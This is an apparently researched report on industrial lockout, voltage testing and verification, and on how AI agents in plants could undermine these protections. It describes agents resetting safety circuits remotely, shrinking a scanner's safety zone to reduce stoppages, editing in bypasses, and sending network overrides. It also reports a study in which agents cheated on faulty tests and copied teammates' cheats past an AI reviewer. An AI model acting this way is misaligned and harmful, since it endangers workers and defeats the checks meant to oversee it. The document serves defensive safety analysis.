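Suppose, for illustration, that a padlock never fails but workers skip it on one short job in 20. In 100,000 short jobs, 5,000 would have no protection. An automatic interlock that fails once in 10,000 jobs would leave only ten unprotected. But workers can defeat interlocks too, for instance by taping a spare magnet to a guard switch. If they did so on one job in 50, another 2,000 jobs would be unprotected. The comparison depends much more on how often workers bypass the safeguards than on how often the relays fail.

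Peters also took it as a sign that the lockout rule does not work that it is regularly among OSHA's ten most-cited standards. This argument is less persuasive because many of the citations are for paperwork and training. An employer that lets its lockout procedures go out of date may do the same with the risk assessments for its safety circuits.

Other specialists share at least part of her view. Lawrence Halprin, a lawyer who has worked on lockout for decades, told 3E that the rule was already outdated when OSHA adopted it. The American Society of Safety Professionals, which publishes Z244.1, wants employers to choose controls through a documented risk assessment. Adele Abrams, a lawyer who has handled hundreds of workplace deaths, agrees that technology has overtaken the rule and that employers should not need variances for well-established devices such as laser guards.

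Abrams also told 3E about an accident that gives reason for caution. A contractor and the company that hired it misunderstood each other about a shutdown procedure in a computer-based lockout system. A crew then powered down a computer, and equipment that workers believed was isolated came back on while an electrician was working on it. The electrician nearly died in the arc flash, an explosive burst of heat from an electrical arc.

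Supporters could fairly reply that this was a bad design, since a safety-rated circuit should cut the power when its controller shuts down and this one apparently did the opposite. The account gives no date or site, so nobody can check whether the system had a safety rating. But better relays would not have corrected the misunderstanding. A padlock on an open disconnect would have protected the electrician whatever the two companies believed about the computer, which is a large advantage on a site with several contractors.

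Peters conceded that electronics can fail in ways a padlock cannot, so she recommended adding validated alternatives to the rule while keeping traditional lockout as an option. This is reasonable for jams and adjustments, where workers would often otherwise use no lock at all. It is much less convincing for a job like the one on P-101. The fitter will be there for hours, so a lock adds relatively little time, and stopping the motor leaves the liquid in the casing.

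### What acceptance would mean for agents

If a control circuit counts as isolation, the worker's protection depends on anything that can change the circuit's logic, reset or settings. A site that uses a programmable safety circuit therefore needs to know what the agent can reach to be sure that the motor has no power, which is unnecessary with a padlocked disconnect.

The reset is the most obvious way an agent could start a machine with a worker inside. A worker might open a gate, enter a production cell and let the gate swing shut. If the safety PLC accepts a reset from the control room screen, an agent with access to that screen could reset the circuit and then start the machine. Every relay would work correctly, and the log would show a normal reset and start.

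A change to a setting would be harder to notice. Some machines use a laser scanner that stops the motion when somebody walks into a set zone. If the machine takes half a second to stop and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the edge of the zone must be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, before any safety margin. Suppose an agent, asked to reduce unnecessary stoppages, shrinks the zone from 1.5 metres to 0.5. A person would then reach the still-moving machine about 0.3 seconds after the scanner detected them. The scanner would report no fault, and stoppages would fall as requested.

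The agent could also change the safety program. Engineers often write a temporary bypass to test a machine with the guard open. An agent that edits the program, perhaps through an engineer's laptop, could leave the bypass on or apply it to the wrong gate. Two-channel comparison would not catch the change, because both channels would receive the same edit. In terms of the contactor example, the edit is a common-cause failure that the calculated failure rate leaves out.

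Peters praised networked isolation systems because they record every login, change of energy state and attempted override. These records would help investigators, but if a system accepts overrides over the network, an agent may be able to send one. A site can avoid that risk and still get the records by using a one-way link that physically cannot carry data into the safety system.

Under the 2008 letter, the employer has to show that its PLC system is effective. Peters proposed that, where an employer has documented an alternative, OSHA should have to prove it ineffective. For agents, the burden of proof seems better left with the employer. Some respondents to the SANS survey did not know whether their own AI systems could write to the control system, and an outside inspector is unlikely to know more than they do.

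Safety-rated circuits are still a useful defence against agents when workers would otherwise have no lock. On a two-minute job, a hard-wired guard switch blocks an agent's start command even if nobody has filled in a permit. The danger is in assuming that a circuit an agent can alter gives the same protection as one it cannot alter.

### Conditions that would keep an agent out

The most familiar condition is that the worker carries a key, but the protection depends on what removing the key does. If it opens contacts in the wiring that feeds the contactor coils, no program can close them. If it only changes an input to a safety PLC, someone who edits the program can make the PLC ignore that input. The worker may not be able to tell which kind of key they have, so the site has to check the wiring diagram and test the circuit.

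Existing rules and standards already contain some of the necessary conditions, though mostly for other reasons:

| Condition | What it would prevent | Where it already applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The worker holds a personal lock or key | A restart while the worker is inside | The lockout rule requires personal locks for full servicing, and Nucor's system used a trapped key in a group lockbox. The minor-servicing exception does not specify a key |
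| The key or switch breaks the circuit in hardware | A program change that ignores the key | General Motors' system had hardware that other controls could not bypass. OSHA has no general requirement for this in minor servicing |
| A person resets the circuit by hand at the machine | A reset over the network | ISO 13849-1 requires a deliberate manual reset, which an agent's message would not satisfy on a plain reading |
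| Only authorised people can change logic and settings | A smaller scanner zone or a forgotten bypass | ISO 13849-1 requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings, such as a password |
| The safety circuit has no network write path | Any remote change by an agent | The 2024 edition of Z244.1 covers cybersecurity, but OSHA's letters on control circuits do not require this |

The password is the weakest of these conditions. It stops an agent without authorisation, but a site may have given the agent an engineer's account so that it can adjust settings. The site would then formally meet the standard's requirement, even though the agent could still shrink the scanner zone. A rule for AI agents would need to explicitly bar them from changing safety settings, or require a person at the machine to approve each change with a physical switch.

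Having no network path is stronger protection, but a path can reappear. A vendor might fit a remote-support modem, or an engineer might connect a laptop running an agent. The site would have to check for such connections whenever it changed the equipment. A hard-wired relay needs less checking because it has no program that a new connection could reach.

For a short job, the safest arrangement would therefore be a hard-wired circuit that the worker's own key holds open, with a reset button at the machine. It would meet every condition in the table without anyone having to know what the agent can do. The supply side of the contactors would still be at 480 volts, so an electrician could not treat the inside of the motor panel as dead.

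## Testing for absence of voltage

The padlock on P-101's disconnect keeps the pump from turning while a fitter replaces the seal. An electrician replacing the motor starter will touch the conductors, and a locked switch does not prove they are dead. The switch may feed a different panel, one of its blades may have stuck closed, or a second supply may reach the same terminals. The electrician therefore measures the voltage at the place of work and treats every conductor as live until the test is complete.

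### The test step by step

The electrician first checks that the tester shows the right voltage on a live source, such as a working socket or a battery-powered proving unit. P-101's motor has three supply conductors, called phases. The electrician measures the voltage between each pair of phases and from each phase to earth, six measurements in all, and then checks the tester on the live source again.

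| Step | Errors it can catch |
| --- | --- |
| Prove the tester on a live source | Flat battery, broken lead, blown fuse, selector on the wrong setting |
| Measure from each phase to earth | One phase still live, or two phases live at the same voltage |
| Measure between phases | A live circuit when the earth connection is bad |
| Do all this on the parts to be touched | A mislabelled switch, or a second supply |
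| Prove the tester again | A tester that failed during the measurements |

Measurements to earth and between phases are both needed because each covers a fault that the other can miss. On a common type of 480-volt supply, each phase is at about 277 volts to earth. Suppose one blade of the disconnect stays closed when the handle moves to "off". The small transformer that powers the panel's control circuit connects that phase to a second one, so both sit at 277 volts and the tester reads zero between them. Only the readings to earth show that those two conductors are live. Now suppose the electrician's earth point is a painted bolt that makes no contact. Every reading to earth will be zero, even on a fully live circuit, but the readings between phases will show 480 volts.

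The final check is necessary even though the electrician already has all six readings, because a tester that fails on the second measurement will read zero on the other four whatever the voltage.

A passed test is also weaker evidence of isolation at some points in the circuit than at others. If an agent has stopped P-101 but the disconnect is still closed, an electrician at the motor terminals will read zero on all six measurements because the starter is open. The agent's next start command would put 480 volts on those terminals. Inside the panel, the electrician can measure on the supply side of the starter, where the voltage is present even when the starter is open. A test at the motor depends on the earlier lockout and attempted start to show that the circuit is isolated.

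### 29 CFR 1910.333 and NFPA 70E

In most American workplaces, 29 CFR 1910.333, *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), requires this test. Before anyone may treat a circuit as dead, a "qualified person" (someone trained in the equipment's electrical hazards) must operate the controls or otherwise verify that the equipment cannot restart. A qualified person must then use test equipment on the parts to which workers will be exposed. The tester must also check for induced voltage, which a nearby live cable can create in a disconnected one, and for backfeed, which is power arriving from an unexpected direction.

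The rule does not mention AI. Like the lockout rule, it bars control-circuit devices as the sole means of de-energizing equipment, so an agent's stop command is not enough under either rule. The rule also requires workers to discharge capacitors that could hurt someone, because they can hold a charge long after the disconnect opens.

The federal rule requires a check of the tester immediately before and after the measurement only on circuits above 600 volts. P-101 runs at 480 volts, so an electrician could satisfy that paragraph without checking the tester. NFPA 70E, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for electrical safety at work, covers this case because its instruction has no minimum voltage. e-Hazard's *OSHA Replies to Question on Verification for Zero Energy State* quotes the instruction, which is to test phase to phase and phase to ground, and to verify the tester on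 a known voltage source before and after each test. NFPA 70E is voluntary, but many employers build their electrical safety programmes on it.

The 2024 edition devotes eight steps to making equipment electrically safe, and Brainfiller's *2027 NFPA 70E* notes that the voltage test is the seventh. The same edition added a requirement to test at the point of work, according to e-Hazard's *What Changes Were Adopted by NFPA 70E in 2024?*

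*2027 NFPA 70E Update* (Phillips, 2026) describes a new requirement in the 2027 edition for additional tests where a voltage test alone does not show that a circuit is de-energized. Phillips, a member of the standard's technical committee, gives the examples of airfield lighting and the output side of current transformers, which are used in metering. In such circuits, a hazardous current may flow even when the voltage is very low, so the electrician must also test for current. Phillips wrote before the edition was published, but Grace Technologies' *NFPA 70E 2027* lists the same addition among the edition's changes.

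For systems above 1,000 volts, the 2027 text covers testers that sense voltage without touching the conductor. According to a note, these testers need a minimum voltage to work, so they can show only the absence of *detectable* voltage.

NFPA (2026) announced in June that the new edition also requires an additional person during justified energized work that puts the worker at risk of injury. Electrical Contractor's *Is a Second Person Needed* describes the requirement as limited and absence-of-voltage testing as exempt, so an electrician may still test P-101's panel alone. Nothing in Phillips' account of the major changes to the article on de-energizing would let a remote or networked reading replace the test.

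### Why a remote zero is weaker evidence

Many motor panels contain a meter that reports the supply voltage to the PLC, so an agent may be able to read "P-101: 0 volts". That reading can be wrong, or true but irrelevant, for several reasons:

- The meter usually connects to the conductors through small fuses. If a sensing fuse blows, the meter receives nothing and reports zero while the conductors stay at 480 volts.
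- A broken or loose lead has the same effect.
- The meter may be on another circuit, because somebody swapped two labels or entered the wrong address in the PLC.
- Power may reach the work from elsewhere. Some motors contain a small heater that keeps out damp while the motor is off. It has its own supply, so the motor's terminal box can hold live conductors when the main supply is dead.

A zero reading is an unreliable sign of safety because a failed instrument can also produce it. Engineers partly solve this problem by sending readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, where 4 means zero. If the signal wire breaks, the current falls to 0 milliamps and the PLC can detect the fault. But if a sensing fuse blows between the circuit and the meter, the meter still sends 4 milliamps, the same signal it sends when the voltage is zero.

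An agent could check the voltage trend instead of relying on a single reading. If the trend shows 480 volts until an operator opened the disconnect at 9:02 and zero afterward, the meter was evidently working just beforehand. This resembles the first proving step and is good evidence against an old blown fuse, but it doesn't protect against a mislabelled circuit. If the switch and the meter labelled "P-101" both belong to P-102, the reading will still drop when expected, which makes the wrong conclusion more convincing.

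Mislabelling can easily account for most of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in 1,000 isolations leave the conductors live, 4 of them because somebody mislabelled the circuit. A remote reading on the same mislabelled circuit shows zero in all 4 cases. If it also has a 2% chance of missing the fifth case, the risk remaining after the reading is 4 + (1 × 0.02), or 4.02 in 1,000.

A local test on the conductors the electrician will touch does not depend on the label. If it misses one live conductor in 1,000, the remaining risk is 5 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 5 in a million.

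| Check | Live conductors missed per million isolations |
| --- | --- |
| No check | 5,000 |
| Remote reading | 4,020 |
| Remote reading from a perfect meter | 4,000 |
| Local test | 5 |
| Local test that people skip on one job in 100 | About 55 |

With these numbers, the local test is about 800 times better, and a more accurate meter barely improves the remote reading. The last row shows that human habits limit the local test much more than the instrument does. A site that skipped the test on most jobs would lose nearly all of the test's advantage.

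The calculation also assumes that the electrician tests for voltage where the work will be done. If the electrician tests at the switch labelled P-101 and then works on a panel somewhere else, the test is a remote reading, even though it was taken by hand.

### Indicator lamps and permanently mounted testers

To test with a handheld instrument, an electrician must open the panel and bring probes close to conductors that may be live. Occupational Health & Safety's *Listing Requirements Help Absence-of-Voltage Testers Become a Better Way* (2019) cites a survey in which 18.3% of facilities had an injury involving handheld voltage testers over five years. The article promotes an alternative product, and the figure does not show how many tests those facilities carried out. Still, handheld testing does expose electricians to danger, so employers have looked for ways to test with the door closed.

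The simplest voltage indicator is a set of lamps that light when the conductors are live. In 2011 a safety consultant asked OSHA whether light-emitting diodes (LEDs) wired to the disconnect could be used to verify the absence of voltage. OSHA replied in December 2012 that neither the lockout rule nor 1910.333 allowed this, and that the LEDs might serve only as a redundant sign that the disconnect was open.

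OSHA reasoned that verification requires a worker to take an affirmative step and that the LED lamps were not test equipment. It also said that 1910.333 generally does not permit testing at a point remote from the parts workers will be exposed to, because somebody may have de-energized the wrong circuit or may be working on the wrong one. A voltage value on an agent's screen has the same weaknesses, and the screen is usually farther from those parts than a lamp is.

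UL 1436, an American product standard, has covered permanently mounted absence-of-voltage testers since September 2016. When a worker presses a button on the outside of the panel, the tester automatically runs the electrician's sequence. It checks itself against a known voltage source, measures between phases and from each phase to ground, and checks itself again. A green lamp lights if every reading is below 3 volts. The lamp stays dark if the tester fails, so a dark lamp never indicates that the panel is safe.

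The tester must also confirm that its leads touch the conductors, because a loose lead would also produce a reading of zero. The electrical manufacturer Panduit sells a tester that connects to each conductor with two separate leads, and the conductor completes the path between them. If one lead falls off, the path breaks and the test fails. Panduit's *VeriSafe 2.0 Absence of Voltage Tester (AVT) Instruction Manual* (2022) warns installers not to join the two leads to each other, because the tester could then not verify that they reach the circuit.

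UL 1436 requires the safety electronics to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 3. SIL grades how reliably a safety function must work, from 1 to 4, and SIL 3 here means less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. As with the safety relays, this figure doesn't include the chance that an installer wires the electronics to the wrong place. Panduit therefore asks the installer to test the device with the power on as well as off, to confirm that the green lamp stays dark on a live circuit. Staff must repeat this check whenever they change the electrical system.

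Panduit's manual lists other limits. The tester does not replace lockout. It should not be connected to parts of a circuit exposed to the high-frequency energy of variable-speed drives, which control many modern pumps. It tests only the point where its leads connect, so other sources of power in the same equipment could still be live. A tester in P-101's panel would suit an electrician replacing the starter, but it would not detect the heater supply in the motor's terminal box.

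Rockwell Automation's *Will the Absence of Voltage Test Become Outdated* quotes an exception in NFPA 70E that allows permanently mounted testers if they are listed for verifying the absence of voltage and test the conductors at the point of work. Canada's standard, CSA Z462, has a similar exception, according to Electrical Business' *Absence of voltage testing*.

OSHA's position is less clear. Its LED letter predates the UL requirements, and a tester that checks its own operation and takes a measurement on demand is much more plausibly test equipment than a lamp is. But OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, the agency's index for 1910.333, still lists the LED letter and lists no letter with a title about UL 1436 testers. An employer who relies on such a tester should at least check that it measures the parts workers will touch.

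### Reading the result over a network

An agent could start one of these tests and read the result today. Panduit sells a network module for its tester and, in a specification sheet, advertises that the test can be started remotely. Panduit's *VeriSafe Network Module User Guide* (2023) explains that software can start the test by writing a single value over EtherNet/IP or Modbus TCP, two common industrial protocols, or a user can click a button on a web page. The module then returns "passed" or a reason for failure, such as a low battery, excess voltage or a disconnected lead.

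Panduit does not let network data replace a reading at the device. Its *VeriSafe Network Module Installation Requirements Manual* (2022) warns that the data has no functional safety rating and "should be used for monitoring only".

The rules lead to the same answer, although nobody wrote them with agents in mind. Under 1910.333, a qualified person must use the test equipment, which rules out an agent. The NFPA 70E exception calls for a test at the point of work. UL 1436 requires the user to start the test, so that it is a deliberate act at the equipment, where look-alike panels and wrong labels are less likely to cause an error. None of these provisions allows a networked result instead. An agent may therefore report what the tester found, but it may not use a "passed" message to declare P-101's conductors dead.

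This restriction is useful even if the network never corrupts a message, because software can select the wrong tester. A worker who presses the button on a panel door tests the panel they are about to open, whereas software selects a tester by its address or name. The name in Panduit's module is a text field that starts blank, and whoever fills it in can confuse P-101 with P-102. That mistake would reintroduce the mislabelling that accounted for most of the risk in the calculation.

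Results also go out of date. The green lamp stays on for five seconds, but the module keeps its two latest results and their times. If a test passes at 9:00 and somebody restores the power at 9:10, the latest stored result is still "passed". A new test would also not show whether anyone had opened the disconnect. The module's data has a field for the disconnect's position, but the guide marks it "not implemented".

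The module's ordinary voltage readings are even weaker evidence. Below 34 volts AC, they are accurate to within plus or minus 7 volts, whereas the tester's own circuit has to detect whether the voltage is under 3 volts. An agent that ignored the test result and relied on a reading of "0 volts" would be using a troubleshooting aid to verify that voltage is absent.

A better way to connect Panduit's tester to other equipment is through its two hard-wired outputs, which have a SIL 3 rating and switch on only while the green lamp is lit. A site could connect them to a safety relay that keeps the panel door locked until the test passes, and no network message could open the door. If the site instead connects them to an ordinary PLC that an agent reads, a program error or an edit can falsify the result before it reaches the agent.

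Panduit requires the primary indicator to be near the tester, but a second indicator with its own button can be up to 500 feet of cable away. The second indicator shows the same rated result, but the person pressing its button loses the advantage of standing at the right panel.

The networked result is useful when the tester finds voltage on a circuit that an electrician has signed off as isolated. The agent should then warn everyone at once, because a false alarm only delays the work, while a false "passed" could kill somebody. Between jobs, the agent could also watch for low batteries and loose leads. The site should copy the results to a separate server, because the module's web page has a button that deletes every entry in its log.

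### Robots that take the measurement

A robot could carry a tester to the panel and touch the probes to the conductors, which would keep the electrician away from a possible arc flash. Unlike the network module, the robot would measure the voltage locally with its own instrument.

The legal position probably depends on who performs the test. The Code of Federal Regulations allows only qualified persons to test electric circuits. If an electrician directs the robot from behind a barrier and reads the tester through a camera, the robot is arguably a long insulated tool and the electrician is still performing the test. This is much harder to argue if an agent steers the robot, interprets the display and reports the result. OSHA's index for 1910.333 has no letter about testing by robots.

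A robot that tests for voltage locally could be much safer than even a good remote reading, despite being less reliable than an electrician. There appears to be no published error rate for such robots, but suppose one missed a live conductor 1% of the time, ten times as often as the electrician in the example. If 5 in 1,000 isolations were live, the robot would leave 50 undetected per million isolations. The remote reading would leave 4,020, about 80 times as many.

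That holds only if the robot measures the conductors that the electrician will later touch. If a panel is mislabeled, a robot that navigates by labels will go to the wrong panel and correctly report zero voltage there. The robot could leave a numbered seal on the conductors it tested, so that the electrician can match the seal to the report before starting work. The Deer Park refinery did something similar when it had workers sign tape at the exact place where they would cut a pipe.

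The robot also needs to show that its probes made contact. Paint or corrosion under a probe tip gives a reading of zero even on a live conductor, a problem a human electrician can often see or feel. Giving each probe two contacts and checking that the metal completes the path between them would verify contact, as the paired leads on a mounted tester do. The robot would have to test its instrument on a live source before and after measuring, and send a continuous recording of all six measurements as well as a written report.

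Even if a robot tests flawlessly, time passes between its measurement and the work, so the lock must already be on the disconnect when the robot tests, and the electrician must be able to see that it is still there. For now, the most defensible use of the robot is to run an extra test before a person opens the panel, with the electrician repeating the measurement by hand.

### Pressure and stored mechanical energy

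Liquids and moving parts need a similar proof. After closing the valves on both sides of P-101, the fitter opens a drain on the casing and lets the liquid out. When the drain stops running, the casing may be empty or the drain may be blocked with sediment, so the fitter has to confirm that the drain is clear.

A pressure gauge needs to be proved, just as a voltage tester does, because a gauge behind its own closed valve may read zero at any pressure. Its zero is believable if it showed normal pressure before the isolation and fell as the casing drained. The fitter can then close the drain and watch the gauge for a while, since a slow rise means that one of the isolation valves is leaking. An agent can monitor the pressure trend well and should raise the alarm if the pressure climbs, but it cannot tell from a steady zero that the line to the sensor is open.

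For machinery, OSHA's 2012 letter includes both the attempted start and a visual check that coasting parts, such as flywheels and saw blades, have stopped. A raised load or compressed spring can be dangerous even when still, so workers lower the load onto a solid support, release the spring, or fit a pin or block that can hold the full force. The electrical rule requires workers to block or release stored mechanical energy that could make a circuit live again, such as a charged spring that closes a circuit breaker.

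Pressure can also invalidate an earlier voltage test. Some pumps have permanent-magnet motors, which generate electricity when the shaft turns. If the discharge valve on such a pump leaked, liquid running back from the tank could spin the pump and put voltage on the motor terminals, even if the disconnect was open and locked and an electrician had measured zero volts there while the shaft was still.

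## Checks by a second person or system

An electrician who tests the wrong panel can follow every step correctly and still get a misleading zero reading. Repeating the test will not reveal the mistake, but a second electrician who finds the panel from the drawing may notice it. OSHA's lockout rule does not generally require a second person, so the fitter on P-101 may verify his or her own isolation, but nuclear sites are stricter.

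### Independent verification at nuclear sites

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) sets out the method for the contractors who run the department's sites. In independent verification, a second person checks the first person's work later and alone. In concurrent dual verification, both people are present. Each identifies the component separately, they agree on the action, and one watches the other carry it out.

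The department prefers the later check because a verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, look at the label, turn the valve and tick the item off will naturally assume that the operator got it right, even if the operator misread the label. When verifiers arrive afterwards, they have to read the label themselves. Some tasks, however, leave nothing reliable to check later, or could do harm before anyone returns.

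| Task | When the second person checks | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing valves and opening breakers | Later and alone | The final position can still show a mistake |
| Hanging lockout tags | Later and alone | The verifier can identify every device afresh |
| Setting a valve partly open by counting turns | During the task | Closing the valve to recount would undo the original setting |
| Tightening bolts in a set order | During the task | The finished cover does not show the order |
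| Fitting a temporary wire that could start a machine | Before and during the task | A mistake could injure somebody at once |

An agent's start command is most like the temporary wire. A later check would find P-101 running, but by then a fitter with a hand on the shaft could already be injured. Any second check on a start command must therefore happen before the command reaches the PLC.

The guide recommends checking isolations locally unless radiation or another hazard prevents it, because faults in remote indicators have sometimes gone unnoticed for a long time. To check that a hand valve is closed, the verifier tries to turn it further closed, and it moves only if it was open. Nobody may turn a valve once it has a danger tag, so the verifier then confirms that it is the right valve and looks for other signs of its position.

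A verifier who finds a discrepancy must not correct it, but must stop and tell a supervisor, because the verifier may be wrong. The same restriction makes sense for an agent that checks isolations, and a site can enforce it by giving the agent an account that cannot write to the control system. Without this restriction, the agent might move a valve that was already in the right position, and nobody would have checked the result.

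A weakness of the method that matters for agents is that the verifier uses the same drawings, procedures and labels as the person who did the work. The verifier catches mistakes in reading a drawing but not errors in the drawing itself. If the drawing leaves out a bypass around P-101's discharge valve, both people will leave the bypass open.

The department had a similar problem with reactor calculations. In at least two incidents, staff discovered only during startup that they had miscalculated the control-rod position at which the reactor would reach criticality. The department then required two independent calculations. If staff use a computer code, they must determine the inputs twice, independently, because running the code again on the same wrong number would repeat the error. Two agents working from one equipment list could likewise both repeat an error in the list.

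The guide is advice, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) sets a binding requirement. The order, approved on August 5, covers the department's nuclear facilities in hazard categories 1 to 3. Operators there must decide which equipment and situations need independent verification, and how staff will perform and document it. The order does not mention AI, but it defines the check as one done by "a separate qualified person", which on a plain reading rules out an AI agent. It would not apply to P-101 at an ordinary plant.

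### How well people double-check

In a handbook, the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) asks its assessors to see whether checks of alignment and absence of energy are "truly performed independently". Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how often checks are independent, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) is a study of 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) got an independent one. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the study calls a primed check.

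The required double checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times those with a single check (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Only 36 checks in the sample were independent, so this result is evidence about primed checks and hardly any evidence about independent ones. Over 93% of these doses got a double check of some kind, so a high compliance rate does not show that the checks were independent.

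Where the second check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high for those doses as for unchecked ones. Nurses may have paid more attention to checks they chose to make, or those who make optional checks may be more careful anyway.

*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. If the first nurses were equally accurate in both groups, the second check caught only about 29% of the errors that reached it.

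Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a second nurse were among the main reasons for skipped checks. They also cite earlier work in which each nurse relied on the other to be careful, and junior nurses hesitated to question a senior's preparation. Familiarity also discourages checking. One nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw no need to recheck an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation study, participants completed a median of one of seven double-check items.

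A second person can check separately more easily in a plant than on a hospital ward, because an isolation stays in place for hours and the checker can come later and alone. But a fitter who has isolated P-101 six times this year may reason much as that nurse did.

### People approving an agent's proposals

Many sites will rely on an operator to approve what an agent proposes. The operator may accept the proposal without enough scrutiny, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. There appear to be no published figures on how often plant operators approve an AI agent's commands without examining them.

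The hospital results are a reason to expect problems, though. Operators who read the agent's conclusion before forming their own are making a primed check. They may also be in the position of the junior nurse. According to ERP Today's *Honeywell Pushes Industrial AI into Control Rooms and OT Cybersecurity*, the control-system maker Honeywell wants its agents to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That may well improve ordinary operation, but the person approving a command may then know less about the pump than the agent appears to.

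The operator's job of approving commands is harder in one respect when the agent is rarely wrong. If the agent proposes 50 commands a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, the operator will see a wrong one about every 20 days. An operator who approved every command without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so nobody can tell from the approval log whether the commands are being read.

A site can test whether operators catch an AI agent's errors by planting wrong proposals, with the command path blocked so that none can be carried out. If operators catch all of 59 planted errors, the site can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5% of errors like those. The planted errors have to arrive unannounced, on both day and night shifts, and include mistakes that look reasonable on the screen.

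### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose each of two checks misses 1 error in 100. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a fraction *b* of each check's misses has a cause that defeats both, such as a wrong drawing. Those shared misses occur at a rate of 0.01*b*. The remaining misses coincide only by chance, so:

joint miss rate ≈ 0.01*b* + (0.01(1 − *b*))²

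| Share of misses with a common cause (*b*) | Errors that pass both checks |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 5,050 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 925 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 330 |
| 0.6 | About 1 in 166 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

A shared cause behind 1% of misses almost doubles the joint miss rate. At *b* = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 to that rate and chance contributes 0.000081, so the site cannot get below 1 in 1,000 without removing the shared cause, even if it eliminates every other miss. The same arithmetic applies to the paired contactors in a safety circuit, and reliability engineers call *b* the beta factor.

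Two agents can share sources of error besides telemetry. If they run on the same model, they may misread the same sentence in a procedure. A shared prompt might lead both to assume that zero flow means a pump is off. If both use a list that swaps P-101 and P-102, both will identify the wrong pump.

Using a different model for the second agent reduces only the errors that come from sharing a model. Suppose each agent misses 1 error in 100, and 60% of the first agent's misses come from errors in an equipment list that the second agent also uses. Even if the agents have nothing else in common, about 1 error in 166 will get past both. Having a technician inspect the equipment in person and correct the list would prevent far more of these misses than using a second AI vendor.

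### Errors that language models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even without communicating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match one third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

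The 60% describes what happens once both models have failed. It doesn't measure how often they fail together, so it is not a value for *b*. It matters for a checker that compares its own answer with another agent's, because two different wrong answers would at least raise an alarm, but two identical ones would not. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them.

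Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured joint failure more directly. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, using the models' written answers and also probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate at which both accept a false claim is:

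*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When both rates are small and equal, *ρ* can be used in nearly the same way as *b*. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, two checks that each miss 1 in 100 would both miss about 1 in 273 and 1 in 374, respectively. These figures are only an illustration, because the models in the study were wrong much more often than 1 time in 100.

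Mixing families had an even smaller measured benefit. Both judges accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a site would learn much more by testing the pair it intends to use than by choosing judges from different families.

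Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It involves asking each model separately whether "the disconnect for P-101 is open" and whether "the disconnect for P-101 is closed". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But the check can't distinguish a model that confidently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one from a model that is right, and that error is more likely to hurt the fitter.

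Adding judges to a panel helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. A panel of *n* judges is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between judges, here 0.39. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*, so at that correlation a panel of any size is worth fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

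The accuracy of a check also depends on how the site combines the checkers' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often outvoted it.

For a pump start, it is safer to hold the command if any checker objects, until a person reviews it. However, this delays some safe commands. If 15 checkers each wrongly object to 1% of safe commands, and their errors are independent, together they will hold up about 14% of safe commands. Two or three well-chosen checkers would cause less delay.

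### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that can read one another's work may also copy bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

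Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code, and software marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Ninety-four percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The experiment most relevant to industrial plants added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents doing the work, so sharing a model doesn't necessarily make a checker useless. It had a different task, though, and gained nothing from getting faulty code past a test. Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading, as 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", cheated themselves.

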